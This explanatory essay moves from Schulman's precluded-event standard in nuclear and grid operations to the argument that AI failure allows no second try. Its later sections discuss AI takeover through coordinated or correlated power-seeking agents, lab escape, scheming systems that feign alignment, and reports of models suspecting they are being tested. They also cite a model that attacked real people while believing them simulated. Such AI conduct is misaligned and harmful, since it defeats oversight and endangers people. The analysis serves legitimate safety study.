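# Paul Schulman's "precluded events" and the argument that AI catastrophe allows no second try

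## What is a precluded event?

A precluded event is a failure that an organization commits to preventing in every case, whatever its estimated probability. The escape of radiation from a nuclear plant is the standard example. The term belongs to the study of high-reliability organizations (HROs), which run hazardous technology with very few serious accidents. It comes from Paul Schulman, a political scientist at Mills College in California, and his frequent co-author, the policy analyst Emery Roe.

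People improve most things by trial and error, but an organization that must never let a precluded event happen can't learn from one, so it has to find its mistakes some other way. Writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) similarly argue that a bad enough failure would leave nobody able to study it and try again. How much nuclear plants and power grids can inform that argument depends a good deal on what Schulman and Roe mean by "precluded". Their meaning is stricter than the usual idea of safety and, in places, less settled than it looks.

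### The Berkeley research

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow concluded that catastrophes are bound to happen in highly complex organizations whose processes are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can step in. Karlene Roberts writes in *HRO Has Prominent History* (2003) that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, started the same year to explain success instead. Its founders were Roberts, who studied organizational behavior; Todd La Porte, a political scientist who had flown attack aircraft for the Marines; and Gene Rochlin, a physicist by training.

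The sociologist Mathilde Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, recounts that the group was puzzled by organizations that were doing far better than expected. Everything the researchers had read implied that organizations working under such demanding conditions would sooner or later fail. To see how these ones worked, the group observed air traffic control, the electric operations of the California utility PG&E and later its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, and flight operations on two nuclear aircraft carriers. Over three years, three senior researchers spent five to ten days at sea at a time, learning jobs on the ships and typing up field notes every few hours.

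The idea of a precluded event appeared in early HRO research without the name. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* (2018), reprints a list of criteria that Rochlin drew up in 1993 for deciding what counts as an HRO. One of them, which Rochlin took from La Porte and Paula Consolini, is a reluctance to learn by ordinary trial and error "for fear that the first error will be the last trial". Another, from Schulman, is that such an organization can't easily trade a little safety for a little more output. Bourrier adds that the group had found almost nothing in the existing literature about organizations that must never fail because a single error might end the whole industry.

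Schulman then moved from single plants to networks. He studied California's restructured electricity system with Roe and two Dutch colleagues in *High Reliability and the Management of Critical Infrastructures* (2004), and he and Roe followed it with a book, *High Reliability Management* (2008). Their *A control room metric for evaluating success and failure* (2011) describes HRO research as concerned with keeping up critical services "while precluding catastrophic events". The term "precluded events" was in print by 2016, when Roe and Schulman wrote in *Reliability and Risk* of a "precluded-events standard" under which certain events must never happen. The idea goes back to the early 1990s.

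### Never, as distinct from very rarely

Schulman (2021) explains the idea at length in *Reliability, uncertainty and the management of error*. His examples are a loss of radiation containment at a nuclear plant, sudden and extended blackouts across a high-voltage grid, collisions between airliners under air traffic control, and dangerous bacteria in a big city's water. Each could kill many people in one accident, including people with no connection to the organization responsible. Nobody disputes that these events should be prevented, and any of them would be obvious if it happened.

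Many real harms are not precluded events. Nuclear plants treat slips and falls as any other workplace would. Plant managers also have not focused on the final disposal of spent reactor fuel, although it is an important problem, because they manage on the time scale of their own operations.

Precluded events differ from other events in that HROs commit to preventing them "deterministically (not simply probabilistically)". A probability describes how often something happens over many trials or years, so it doesn't capture the requirement that an event must not happen in any of them. Schulman gives the example of two "hundred-year" events, each with a 1% chance in any given year, that strike in successive years. This might be bad luck, and the 1% estimate could still be right. (If the years are independent, a site has roughly a 1 in 200 chance of such a pair in a fifty-year stretch, so with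 enough sites it will happen at one of them.) But a manager who would accept bad luck as the explanation is not working to a standard that rules out the event in every case and every year.

A small yearly probability is a poor substitute for "never" because the risk accumulates over years and across plants. Suppose, for illustration, that every plant has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophic release each year, independent of other years and other plants. If p is this yearly chance, the probability of at least one release in n plant-years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

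| Illustrative case | Plant-years | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|---|
| One plant, one year | 1 | 0.1% |
| One plant, 50 years | 50 | about 4.9% |
| 100 plants, one year | 100 | about 9.5% |
| 100 plants, 50 years | 5,000 | about 99.3% |

The manager of one plant would have a 95% chance of retiring after a full career without seeing a disaster, and might reasonably conclude that the plant was safe. But a country with a hundred such plants would be almost certain to have a disaster within fifty years. To reduce the country's risk to 1% over that period, each plant would need a yearly chance of disaster of about 1 in 500,000, which no one could confirm by waiting to see.

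Still, declaring that something must never happen does not make its probability zero. Schulman acknowledges this. He writes of being "nearly error-free", and remarks that HROs are only as successful as their first future failure. He also discusses accidents, among them Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Deepwater Horizon, and attributes them to errors over things that people knew or could have known. That reading favors the standard, because it suggests that more careful organizations could have prevented the accidents. It also benefits from hindsight, since people can usually find a warning after a disaster but much less often count the similar warnings that came to nothing.

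The Berkeley research also cannot show how much the commitment lowers the odds. The group picked organizations that already looked reliable, and Roberts concedes that most later work also selects organizations by the outcome it is meant to explain. Without comparing them with equally hazardous organizations that lacked the commitment, researchers cannot separate its effect from that of good equipment, strict regulation or luck.

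The standard does change decisions. In another invented case, operators are unsure about the state of a reactor, and running it for another day adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that would cost $10 billion. The expected loss is $100,000, so if a day's shutdown costs $1 million, comparing costs favors keeping it running. Under a precluded-event standard, the operators can shut it down because they no longer know that it is operating within analyzed conditions. Schulman reports that control operators have shut down reactors for this reason, and that HROs deliberately accept errors of excess caution to suppress errors of overconfidence. The mere possibility of the accident carries more weight than its calculated probability, and preventing it comes before efficiency and even short-term service.

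A defender of cost-benefit analysis could reasonably reply that the $10 billion is too low, or that nobody should trust an estimate as fine as 1 in 100,000, and that a better calculation would also recommend shutting down. Some of the standard's appeal probably does come from distrust of small numbers. The standard also can't be absolute, or no reactor would ever start. Engineers at American plants analyze "design basis" accidents, the ones a plant must avoid or withstand, in probabilistic terms, and they must also consider accidents beyond that list. The most sensible reading is that engineers can still use probability in design and analysis, while the commitment to "never" limits what managers may trade away once the plant is running. It also means that managers should regard even a single release as a breach of the standard, although one release is compatible with a low probability estimate.

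### Events that operators can only avoid

Even well-run infrastructures do not treat every serious failure as a precluded event. Roe and Schulman's 2016 book distinguishes four standards, which reappear in their later paper *An Interconnectivity Framework for Analyzing and Demarcating Real-Time Operations Across Critical Infrastructures*.

| Type of event | Standard | Usual means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
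| Precluded | It must never happen | Technical design, staying within analyzed conditions, correcting early signs of trouble | Radiation release |
| Avoided | It should not happen, but operators can't absolutely prevent it | Weighing risks against benefits and against other risks | Losing a service because a supplier's system failed |
| Inevitable | Society accepts that nobody can prevent it | Insurance, emergency response, recovery | Earthquakes in Indonesia |
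| Compensable | People forgive the failure if learning and improvements follow | New technology, revised procedures, reorganization | Three Mile Island, afterwards |

The last row is slightly at odds with the first. The nuclear industry aims to preclude serious accidents, yet Three Mile Island led to safety improvements. An organization can refuse to rely on accidents as a way of learning and still learn from one that happens, provided that enough of the industry and its public support survive.

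The boundary between precluded and avoided events matters most for the power grid. Schulman put extended blackouts on his 2021 list of catastrophes. But according to *An Interconnectivity Framework*, the operators of energy, water, telecoms and roads manage to the avoided-event standard, partly because they can't preclude failures in the other systems they depend on. For example, when an ice storm in the Pacific Northwest cut the electricity to four water treatment plants, only two backup generators were available, and staff drove to gas stations to get whatever fuel they could find.

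Nuclear plants have more control over the outside conditions that affect them than grid control rooms do. *A control room metric for evaluating success and failure* describes how "guns, gates and guards" stabilize the plants' surroundings, how steady output spares them the daily swings in demand, and how regulation buffers them from competition. A grid control room has to cope with distant fires, bad weather, generators that go offline and millions of customers who come home and switch things on.

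Schulman's list also obscures a difference in how safely these systems can be stopped. Operators can shut down a reactor, and air traffic controllers can close a sector to traffic, giving up some service to prevent a catastrophe. A grid can't be stopped as safely, because the loss of service is itself the catastrophe.

The September 2011 blackout in the American Southwest took 11 minutes, according to FERC and NERC (2012), the federal energy regulator and the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Lines, transformers and generators tripped offline one after another until a single transmission path carried all the power into the San Diego area. The overload triggered an automatic scheme at the San Onofre nuclear station that cut San Diego's utility off from that path. San Diego and the neighboring control area in Baja California lost all power, and San Onofre's reactors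 disconnected from the grid. The reactors lost output but their containment stayed intact, while the grid's failure was very close to what Schulman says must never happen.

So the grid is a mixed example at best, and radiation containment is a clearer one. The later paper still associates the precluded-event standard with a single control room working to keep its own system running, and reserves other standards for operations that span several infrastructures. But Roberts, summarizing a chapter by Schulman and Roe, gives a power outage as an example of an inevitable event. These labels are compatible if they refer to outages of different sizes and to different operators' responsibilities, but the grid as a whole doesn't fit a single category.

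*An Interconnectivity Framework* allows that an organization might also move from one standard to the other because competing organizational or social priorities have eroded its commitment to "never". An outsider could find it hard to tell whether an operator can't preclude a failure or has stopped trying to.

### Public dread and the case of COVID-19

Schulman and Roe argue in *Organizing for Reliability* (2018) that public dread of a hazard, along with regulation, plays a far greater role in reliability than earlier research had acknowledged. Schulman distinguishes this dread from the anger that follows most accidents and then fades. Dread of a radiation release is stable and concerns future accidents. It threatens the organization, which knows what would happen to it after an accident. But it also helps the organization by building support for expensive safety investments, strong regulation,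 and permission to go offline when conditions look wrong.

How much people dread a danger depends only loosely on how many people it kills. Schulman cites official estimates that influenza killed between 12,000 and 61,000 Americans each year from 2010. The country accepted these deaths and did little to prevent them beyond seasonal vaccines. People died one at a time, in different places, and nobody experienced the deaths as a single event that an organization had allowed to happen.

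This is a large part of why he could find no clear precluded event in the COVID-19 pandemic when he wrote about it as the first vaccines went out. Thousands of people were going to die of the disease however well anyone managed it, and his question "How many constitute a precluded event?" has no obvious answer. Scientists were also still learning the new virus's properties, and policymakers had few reliable ways to control its course. A nuclear operator can say exactly what must not happen and can usually tell whether an action makes it more likely, but health officials in 2020 often could do neither.

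Schulman thought the pandemic might yet create the kind of shared dread that a country could build such a standard on, perhaps even with centralized control rooms for managing outbreaks. He thought it just as likely that, after some years without another pandemic, public attention would fade and the organizations responsible would again be short of money.

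## How do operators prevent a failure they must never learn from?

Operators who can't learn from a disaster learn from its precursors, the conditions that can start a chain of errors ending in the precluded event if nobody corrects them. Schulman calls this a precursor strategy. Operators look for precursors, correct them, and stop work if they can't.

### Working back from the accident

Operators start by naming the event they must prevent and tracing how it could happen. At a nuclear plant, one such event is a release of radiation. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so electric pumps must keep cooling it. If a storm cuts the plant off from the grid and the emergency diesel generators fail to start, the fuel can melt, and radiation may escape from the containment building.

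Next, analysts look for precursors, the earlier conditions that make each link more likely. Some are technical, such as a leaking oil seal on a diesel generator, a lost sensor, or an excessive temperature. Schulman also counts organizational conditions, such as a noisy control room, overloaded operators, or departments that have stopped trusting each other. He complains that ordinary risk assessments seldom trace causes back this far, and often record a cause as vaguely as "incorrect operation".

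Managers then set limits on these conditions. American nuclear plants have written rules on how long a reactor may run without a given piece of safety equipment. If operators don't restore the equipment in time, they generally have to shut the reactor down. In December 2023, a false signal shut off an emergency cooling system at the Hatch plant in Georgia. The operators had 14 days to restore it and took about four hours, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

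These precautions protect only against chains of failure that somebody has thought to trace. Perrow starts from this limit when he argues that accidents are inevitable. Small faults can combine in ways that designers didn't plan, and every backup device adds complexity. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues accept much of this but deny that it makes accidents inevitable in whole industries. Engineers can often remove a hazard instead of adding a backup. They can also loosen the coupling, as air traffic control does by keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to fix a mistake. Perrow put nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet none has detonated by accident in more than sixty years. But there have been some horrendous near misses, which could be evidence of good defenses or of good luck.

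To act on what they find, operators also need control variables, which are things they can adjust to change the state of their system. Examples are generation, voltage and transmission routes on a grid, and dam releases in a water supply. Because operators know what these adjustments do, they can agree in advance on which actions are wrong, and Schulman calls such errors "decidable".

In May 2024, an operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee closed a valve on one of two cooling lines while the other was out of service for maintenance, and reopened it four minutes later. No accident followed, but the plant's procedures were enough to show that closing the valve was an error.

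### Stopping when nobody has studied the conditions

Operators sometimes can't tell whether they have crossed a limit. They treat this uncertainty as a precursor to failure too, so they may halt a reactor that is "operating outside of analysis". Schulman divides this uncertainty into three kinds.

| Uncertainty | What may be wrong | Typical question | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | Sensor readings and other inputs | How reliable and precise are these measurements? | Compare several sources and work with ranges |
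| Model | Assumptions about how the system behaves | What if one of our assumptions is wrong? | Try other models and vary the inputs |
| Incompleteness | Something missing from the analysis altogether | What haven't we thought of? | Keep asking, and add what turns up to the list of precursors |

After revising a procedure, a nuclear maintenance manager told supervisors how to present it to their crews: "Don't let them think we've thought of everything."

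The sociologist John Downer doubts that asking is ever enough. Schulman quotes his claim that "some failures are inherently unpredictable and therefore unavoidable". Downer argues that every design rests on theories and tests that could be wrong even when engineers have good grounds for trusting them. His best-known example is the Aloha Airlines jet that lost a large piece of its roof in flight in 1988, after small fatigue cracks joined up in a way its designers had not expected. The example is imperfect, because investigators also faulted the airline's inspections, and a passenger had noticed a crack while boarding and told nobody.

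Still, Downer has identified a real gap, because stopping in unstudied conditions helps only when something looks unfamiliar, and a false assumption can leave everything looking normal. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), he argues that airliners became as safe as they are largely because engineers kept designs stable and investigated crash after crash. If he is right, operators who must never have the accident lack the best way to find such assumptions.

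Stopping also has to be safe. Leveson and colleagues point out that even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier can call off a landing, because the sky around a carrier is usually empty. But at a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

### The California control room

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of the state's high-voltage grid. Roe, Schulman and their Dutch colleagues began studying its control room in 2001, during an electricity crisis. *Transitioning to Autonomy* (Schulman, 2015) treats CAISO as a special kind of high-reliability organization (HRO), whose operators keep the service steady by constantly varying what they do.

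Roe and Schulman sort this work by how unstable the grid is and how many options the operators have. With plenty of spare generation, operators can cope with even high volatility. In the dangerous state, which they call "just-for-now", volatility is high and options are few, so each fix may cause the next problem. Operators try to get out of it quickly, if necessary by declaring an emergency and ordering cuts in demand.

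In the crisis of 2000 and 2001, they spent a lot of time near that edge. They appealed to the public to use less power, and *An Interconnectivity Framework* describes how power producers came to depend on the least reliable generator among them. Even so, de Bruijne and van Eeten report in *Systems that Should Have Failed* that rolling blackouts occurred on only eight days, for 27 hours in all. The lost power would have supplied the state's homes for no more than an hour. Overloads on high-voltage lines and violations of operating limits showed how close the grid was to failure.

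The grid operators also often worked in conditions that had not been analyzed, but they responded very differently from a reactor crew, by improvising, relying on experience and making informal deals by phone. De Bruijne and van Eeten conclude that neither Perrow nor HRO theory would have predicted the result. They also list a gradual redefinition of the reliability norms among the things that helped. That could have been sensible adaptation, but a standard that a failure must never happen would also weaken through gradual redefinition.

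Operators can't shut down a whole grid for safety, but they can shut down part of it, accepting a small failure to prevent one that must not happen. On a hot Saturday in August 2020, CAISO lost about 1,000 megawatts of wind power and then most of the output of another generator. Ten minutes later it ordered cuts of 470 megawatts, which lasted about half an hour, according to Greentech Media's *How California Has Escaped More Rolling Blackouts This Week*. According to RenewEconomy's *Who turned off the lights in California?*, the shift manager can order such cuts without anyone's permission because waiting risks an uncontrolled, cascading blackout.

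An organization can also create its own precursors. In 2004, CAISO installed software that chose the cheapest mix of generation every five minutes. Early on, it called for 5 million megawatts, roughly a hundred times the state's record demand. That error was obvious, but later ones were harder to spot, and operators could no longer tell why the software gave some of its orders. They began entering adjusted demand forecasts to get sensible results. One operator complained that a larger system installed later "squeezes every megawatt out of the system", leaving no slack when something went wrong. Schulman concludes that introducing automation can itself push operators into precursor conditions.

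### Near misses and the NRC's count of them

Near misses give operators some of the lessons of an accident without the damage. American pilots can report them in confidence to a NASA-managed system and get limited protection from penalties in return. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes how analysts noticed from these reports that pilots following a Boeing 757 at the approved distance had nearly lost control in the turbulence behind it. But the warning never reached the right officials at the aviation regulator, who acted only after several accidents.

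People must also recognize a near miss as a warning, but it can look like proof that the safeguards work. For *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations*, Kutsch, Siala and colleagues (2025) interviewed 103 managers at a European defense organization and found that the managers' responses to an incident depended on how serious they thought it was.

The NRC uses numbers to limit this freedom of interpretation. Its analysts estimate how much each reported fault raised the probability of damage to the reactor core. If F₀ is the normal yearly rate of core damage, F₁ is the rate with the fault present, and t is the number of years the fault lasted, the increase is roughly (F₁ − F₀) × t. The NRC counts a fault as a precursor if the increase is at least one in a million.

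Suppose a broken diesel generator raises the yearly rate from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The added probability is about 5 in a million over 94 days, well above the threshold, but about 1 in 100 million over four hours.

When a reactor has tripped, the analysts instead estimate how likely core damage was from that point, and the threshold can be higher. They put that probability at 6 in a million for a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana in March 2024. The fire didn't count because Waterford's threshold for such events is 18 in a million.

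Nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, and the NRC identified ten precursors that year. It counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the program began. Two of the 74 account for about 65% of the total added risk. Emergency diesel generator failures have become more common, with 16 precursors of this kind in the last three years, matching the program's record.

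The counts also show a weakness in the strategy. Operators can't leave a precursor zone if they don't know they are in one, and eight of the ten precursors in 2024 were faults that lasted between about three months and a year.

Leveson and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that HRO researchers confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, but reliable parts can still cause an accident together. Every component of the Mars Polar Lander worked as specified during its descent in 1999, but the software mistook the jolt of the unfolding legs for a touchdown and shut off the engines.

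Schulman's operators understand part of this distinction, since they give up output to stay safe. But event reports mostly describe faults, so a program that screens those reports would probably miss a dangerous interaction between parts that were all working. The NRC does catch some combinations of faults by checking whether separate faults overlapped in time.

### What the industry learned from Three Mile Island

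The precursor program itself came out of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve lifted nine times and then stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The Davis-Besse crew closed off the leak in time. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but no warning went out before the accident. The manufacturer's training simulator didn't help either, because it could not reproduce what the Three Mile Island crew saw.

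According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a review group recommended in 1978 that the agency analyze precursors. The NRC set up a program to do this only after the accident. The industry also founded an institute to share operating experience among plants, and regulators came to require simulators that matched the control rooms.

Schulman notes that people regard Three Mile Island as a milestone in making reactors more reliable. His rule forbids managers to rely on a meltdown for lessons, but it allows them to study one that happens anyway. The accident was extremely expensive, but the industry could learn from it without a major release of radiation because the containment held and very little escaped. In that respect, it was a near miss.

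Even with the program in place, Davis-Besse came close again. In 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of its reactor vessel. The NRC put the added probability of core damage at 6 in 1,000, above its threshold of 1 in 1,000 for a "significant" precursor. As of 2024, no later event had passed that threshold. Such leaks were already a known precursor, and the NRC had wanted plants at risk of them to inspect by the end of 2001, but it let Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, keep the plant running until mid-February.

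### Did somebody already know?

Schulman also uses his reading of past disasters to answer Perrow and Downer. He worries less about the unknowable than about "unknown knowns", things that somebody knew or could have worked out, but that the people who needed them either never heard about or ignored.

Before the Chernobyl accident, the reactor's designers knew of a danger that its crew did not understand. Tests in 1983 on a reactor of the same type in Lithuania had shown that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the power instead of lowering it. In April 1986, the crew ran a test at very low power with most of the rods withdrawn, then pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the power surged. By the time they pressed the button, shutting down the reactor had become dangerous, so a rule to stop when in doubt would have had to take effect much earlier.

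At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami of about 14 meters flooded a plant designed for less than 6. The owner, TEPCO, had an internal estimate from 2008 of waves up to 15.7 meters and responded by asking for more study. Experts disputed the model behind the estimate. A Tokyo court held former executives liable in 2022, but a higher court reversed the ruling in 2025, finding that they could not have foreseen the disaster. This may be a hard case under an ordinary negligence standard, but it is much easier under a precluded-event standard, since a credible possibility of losing all power should have been enough to make TEPCO act.

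The North American blackout of August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people, gives Downer more support. A hidden software bug silenced the alarms in FirstEnergy's Ohio control room, and operators didn't realize they were missing anything. The same software had run for about three million hours across its users without showing the fault. But the lines that failed first had sagged into overgrown trees, a familiar cause of blackouts, and neighboring operators had phoned to ask about the trouble. No one could reasonably have predicted the bug, but trimming the trees would probably have prevented the blackout.

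These cases support Schulman, subject to the problem of hindsight. The NRC counted 74 precursors in ten years and no meltdowns, which gives a rough idea of how many warnings are not followed by disaster. Operators can't tell beforehand which precursor matters, so they have to correct them all, which is feasible with about seven a year among more than ninety reactors.

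## Why might an AI catastrophe allow no second try?

The nuclear industry could learn from Three Mile Island because the accident left plants, regulators and engineers in place. Even after Chernobyl, engineers modified the other reactors of the same design. Some writers on AI think the worst failure of an advanced system would leave nobody able to make such changes, because the system would kill people or permanently take away their power to correct it.

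Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gave this argument its best-known form in *AGI Ruin* (2022). The essay lists reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to kill everyone. The third is that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment here means giving an AI system goals that humanity can survive. The argument has four premises:

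1. Some future AI system, or several together, could disempower humanity if they tried.
2. If they succeeded, people could not correct the failure and try again.
3. People must therefore develop their safety methods on weaker systems, whose failures are survivable.
4. Methods that work on the weaker systems may fail on the stronger one.

If all four are true, the methods have to work the first time they are really needed, under conditions where nobody has tried them. Yudkowsky doesn't think this makes the problem impossible in principle. He expects that people with a hundred years and unlimited retries would solve it.

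The second premise is nearly true by definition, since people who can recover and try again haven't been disempowered. The third follows from the first two. But as Joe Carlsmith points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), having only one try is not alarming in itself. Anyone who sips from a bottle of water makes a critical try on the assumption that it isn't poisoned. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it would not. They had good reason to trust that conclusion, even though they could never have learned from an error. The argument is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely, so it depends mostly on the fourth premise.

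### When could AI systems take over?

Yudkowsky ties the first critical try to a "dangerous" level of intelligence. His examples include an AI that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself on them, and an AI that can design self-replicating nanomachines. The first premise requires only that the AI have some route to power, so it doesn't depend on the nanomachines, which many readers find far-fetched.

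Carlsmith, a philosopher, asks when AI systems would have a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. Once they have it, people can no longer rely on the systems being unable to do this and have to rely on them choosing not to. He distinguishes four kinds of advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What would be enough for a takeover | How people might avoid it |
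|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries, without help from other agents | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single agent |
| Coordination | Several agents try together | Depend less on AI agents to restrain other agents, or keep them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Several agents seek power separately within a short period | Very hard, because the agents don't need to communicate |
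| Long-term correlation | Several agents seek power separately over a long period | Notice and correct each case before the next |

A single agent could gain a unilateral advantage by copying or improving itself very quickly, or because its developer started far ahead of everyone else. If power stays spread out and defenses keep improving, it might be that no agent gains such an advantage. Carlsmith thinks people should aim for this.

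Many of the defenders against AI agents would probably be AI agents too. A company might need a superhuman agent to protect its network from a superhuman hacker, and an army might need AI to face another army's AI. Together, these agents could overpower humanity even if none of them could do it alone. People could still keep them from coordinating, for example by monitoring their communication, or could use simpler tools whose behavior engineers can check. But Carlsmith thinks that if AI development continues unabated, some group of agents will probably gain a coordination advantage eventually.

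Cutting off communication between agents would not prevent correlated failures. A war or a natural disaster might give many agents a reason to seize power at once, and one visible attempt might prompt others. Failures are easier to handle when there is more time between them. If an agent escapes from a laboratory and spreads across one country's servers, and an unrelated agent does the same elsewhere six months later, people may have dealt with the first by then. If they can't recover in that time, even loosely related failures would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

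In a 2026 essay on what he calls "oneshotness" or "irretrievability", Yudkowsky responded to a plan to have AI systems police one another. He writes that if the whole arrangement fails, everyone is dead, so the plan is part of the single try. He also expects superintelligent systems to make deals with one another that exclude humans. He is right that such a plan doesn't remove the critical try, but the plan could delay that try or improve its odds. Carlsmith's categories are useful for judging how much.

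### Surviving more than once

Getting the first critical try right may not be enough, because developers may go on to build a more powerful system with the same kind of advantage. The risk accumulates over tries, as a small yearly risk does at a nuclear plant. If the tries are independent and each has a 99% chance of going well, the chance that all of them go well is about 90% for ten tries and about 37% for a hundred.

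The tries probably wouldn't be independent, since developers would reuse methods and assumptions. If each of ten tries has a 99% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is between 90% and 99%, however the tries are related. It would be near 99% if every try depended on the same unknown fact. One possible example, from Carlsmith, is whether training tends to produce "scheming" systems, which pretend to be aligned in order to gain power later. If it never does, developers might be safe from scheming on every try without having solved anything.

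Learning between tries matters more. If developers learned enough from each success to halve the risk of the next try, starting from 1%, the chance of ever failing would stay below 2%.

If one careful developer stopped, others could still build a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading developer can build something that could destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He thinks that even if every major developer stopped together, this would only delay the danger unless progress in both hardware and software halted worldwide.

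### Why might tested methods fail?

Yudkowsky accepts in *AGI Ruin* that people can learn a great deal from weaker systems, but he worries that the conditions that make an experiment safe also make it unrepresentative. An AI that has no chance of overpowering its developers has little reason to try, so its good behavior is weak evidence of what it would do with a real chance. In the 2026 essay, he compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion, which is a far greater temptation even if their character is the same.

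Some problems might not appear until a system is dangerous. For example, an AI might act more aligned than it is to deceive its developers. Yudkowsky reasons that if deception emerges about midway through the sequence of problems, around half of the problems will first emerge in systems that may already be deceiving people. He acknowledges that "half" is a guess made from ignorance. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them accurately, and find solutions that still worked on the stronger system.

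The 2026 essay supports this reasoning mainly with cases from engineering and war. The first concerns Viking 1, a lander that NASA launched toward Mars in 1975. Nobody could repair it on Mars, so its engineers designed it to accept new software by radio. By November 1982 its battery was wearing out, and they sent an update to stop it from discharging too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. With the antenna pointing the wrong way, the lander could no longer receive updates, including one that would have fixed the mistake. The engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing, but they never regained contact.

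Yudkowsky argues that the radio link was a good idea but did not change the basic problem that the lander was on Mars. Once the link itself failed, the engineers had no other way to control the lander. Developers likewise plan to retrain or shut down an AI system that misbehaves, and those plans depend on the means of correction surviving the failure. An AI might also attack those means deliberately, whereas the battery update disabled the lander's link by accident.

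Viking 1 is an imperfect example of a single attempt that failed, because it was the first American spacecraft to land on Mars and worked for more than six years on a mission planned for 90 days. One commenter on the essay objected that the fatal error was made on Earth, so more careful checking could have caught it before anyone sent the update. A precursor strategy is meant to catch this kind of error.

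Mars Observer is a better example of conditions that tests didn't cover. NASA lost contact with the spacecraft in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that propellant leaked past valves during the 11-month flight and then exploded in the fuel lines. NASA understood the physics and had experience with earlier probes, but it had never flown that spacecraft for 11 months before.

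The essay's last major case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 against a German invasion. Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest in May 1940, and France fell before it could change its defenses. Commenters corrected this history, and one cited the historian Bret Devereaux to explain that the line was meant to push a German attack into the Low Countries, where French forces could meet it. But the Germans also broke through weakly held positions near the Ardennes, moved fast and encircled the Allied armies. The wider plan was therefore more at fault than the fortifications, and French commanders had dismissed war games that pointed to the danger.

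The corrected version still shows a country losing its only chance, but Germany also had only one chance and won. As another commenter said, a side in a war only needs to make fewer mistakes than its opponent. An AI attempting a takeover might also have only one try, though stopping it would not necessarily stop the next AI.

### Learning something and learning enough

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who agrees with much of *AGI Ruin*, complained that Yudkowsky often slides between claiming that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and claiming that they can't learn anything about it from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano accepts the first claim but expects ordinary research and development to provide a lot of useful feedback. Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, argued that the framing plays down trial and error on non-critical tries. AI systems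 may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to improve their methods.

Carlsmith adds that people might catch an AI attempting a takeover and learn from that survivable failure. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, usually by practicing in conditions that are similar enough but less dangerous. Two months before Apollo 11 landed, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometers of the surface.

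Yudkowsky replies that the question is whether people will learn enough, and that he never said they would learn nothing. Mars Observer would have failed sooner without the lessons of earlier probes, but even with them it didn't get into orbit around Mars. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the possibility of experiments is enough to refute him.

Several researchers who discussed the essay replied that they already agreed on this point. They said the dispute is mainly about how much of what people learn from weaker systems carries over to stronger ones, which historical analogies can't settle. They seem to be right. Yudkowsky's examples show that serious people can test carefully and still fail, but he chose them because they ended in failure, and someone else could choose a success such as Apollo 11.

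It is more useful to ask, as one commenter proposed, how much a try differs from all earlier tries combined. If AI capabilities grow in small steps, the first critical try might closely resemble the last non-critical one. Yudkowsky answers that it would differ in one decisive way, because a takeover could work. That difference matters most if AI systems can recognize it and act on it. Researchers can't yet study this with a system capable of taking over, but they can study whether current models behave differently when they suspect a test.

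### Do models behave the same in tests and in real use?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

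The figure shows that developers can no longer assume a model will mistake a test for real work. It doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 concluded it was in a test, or that it behaved better as a result. To know how well a model can tell tests from real use, researchers would also need to know how often it suspects a test during real work. That suspicion can be wrong. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that an earlier model often reasoned that the real people it was attacking were simulated.

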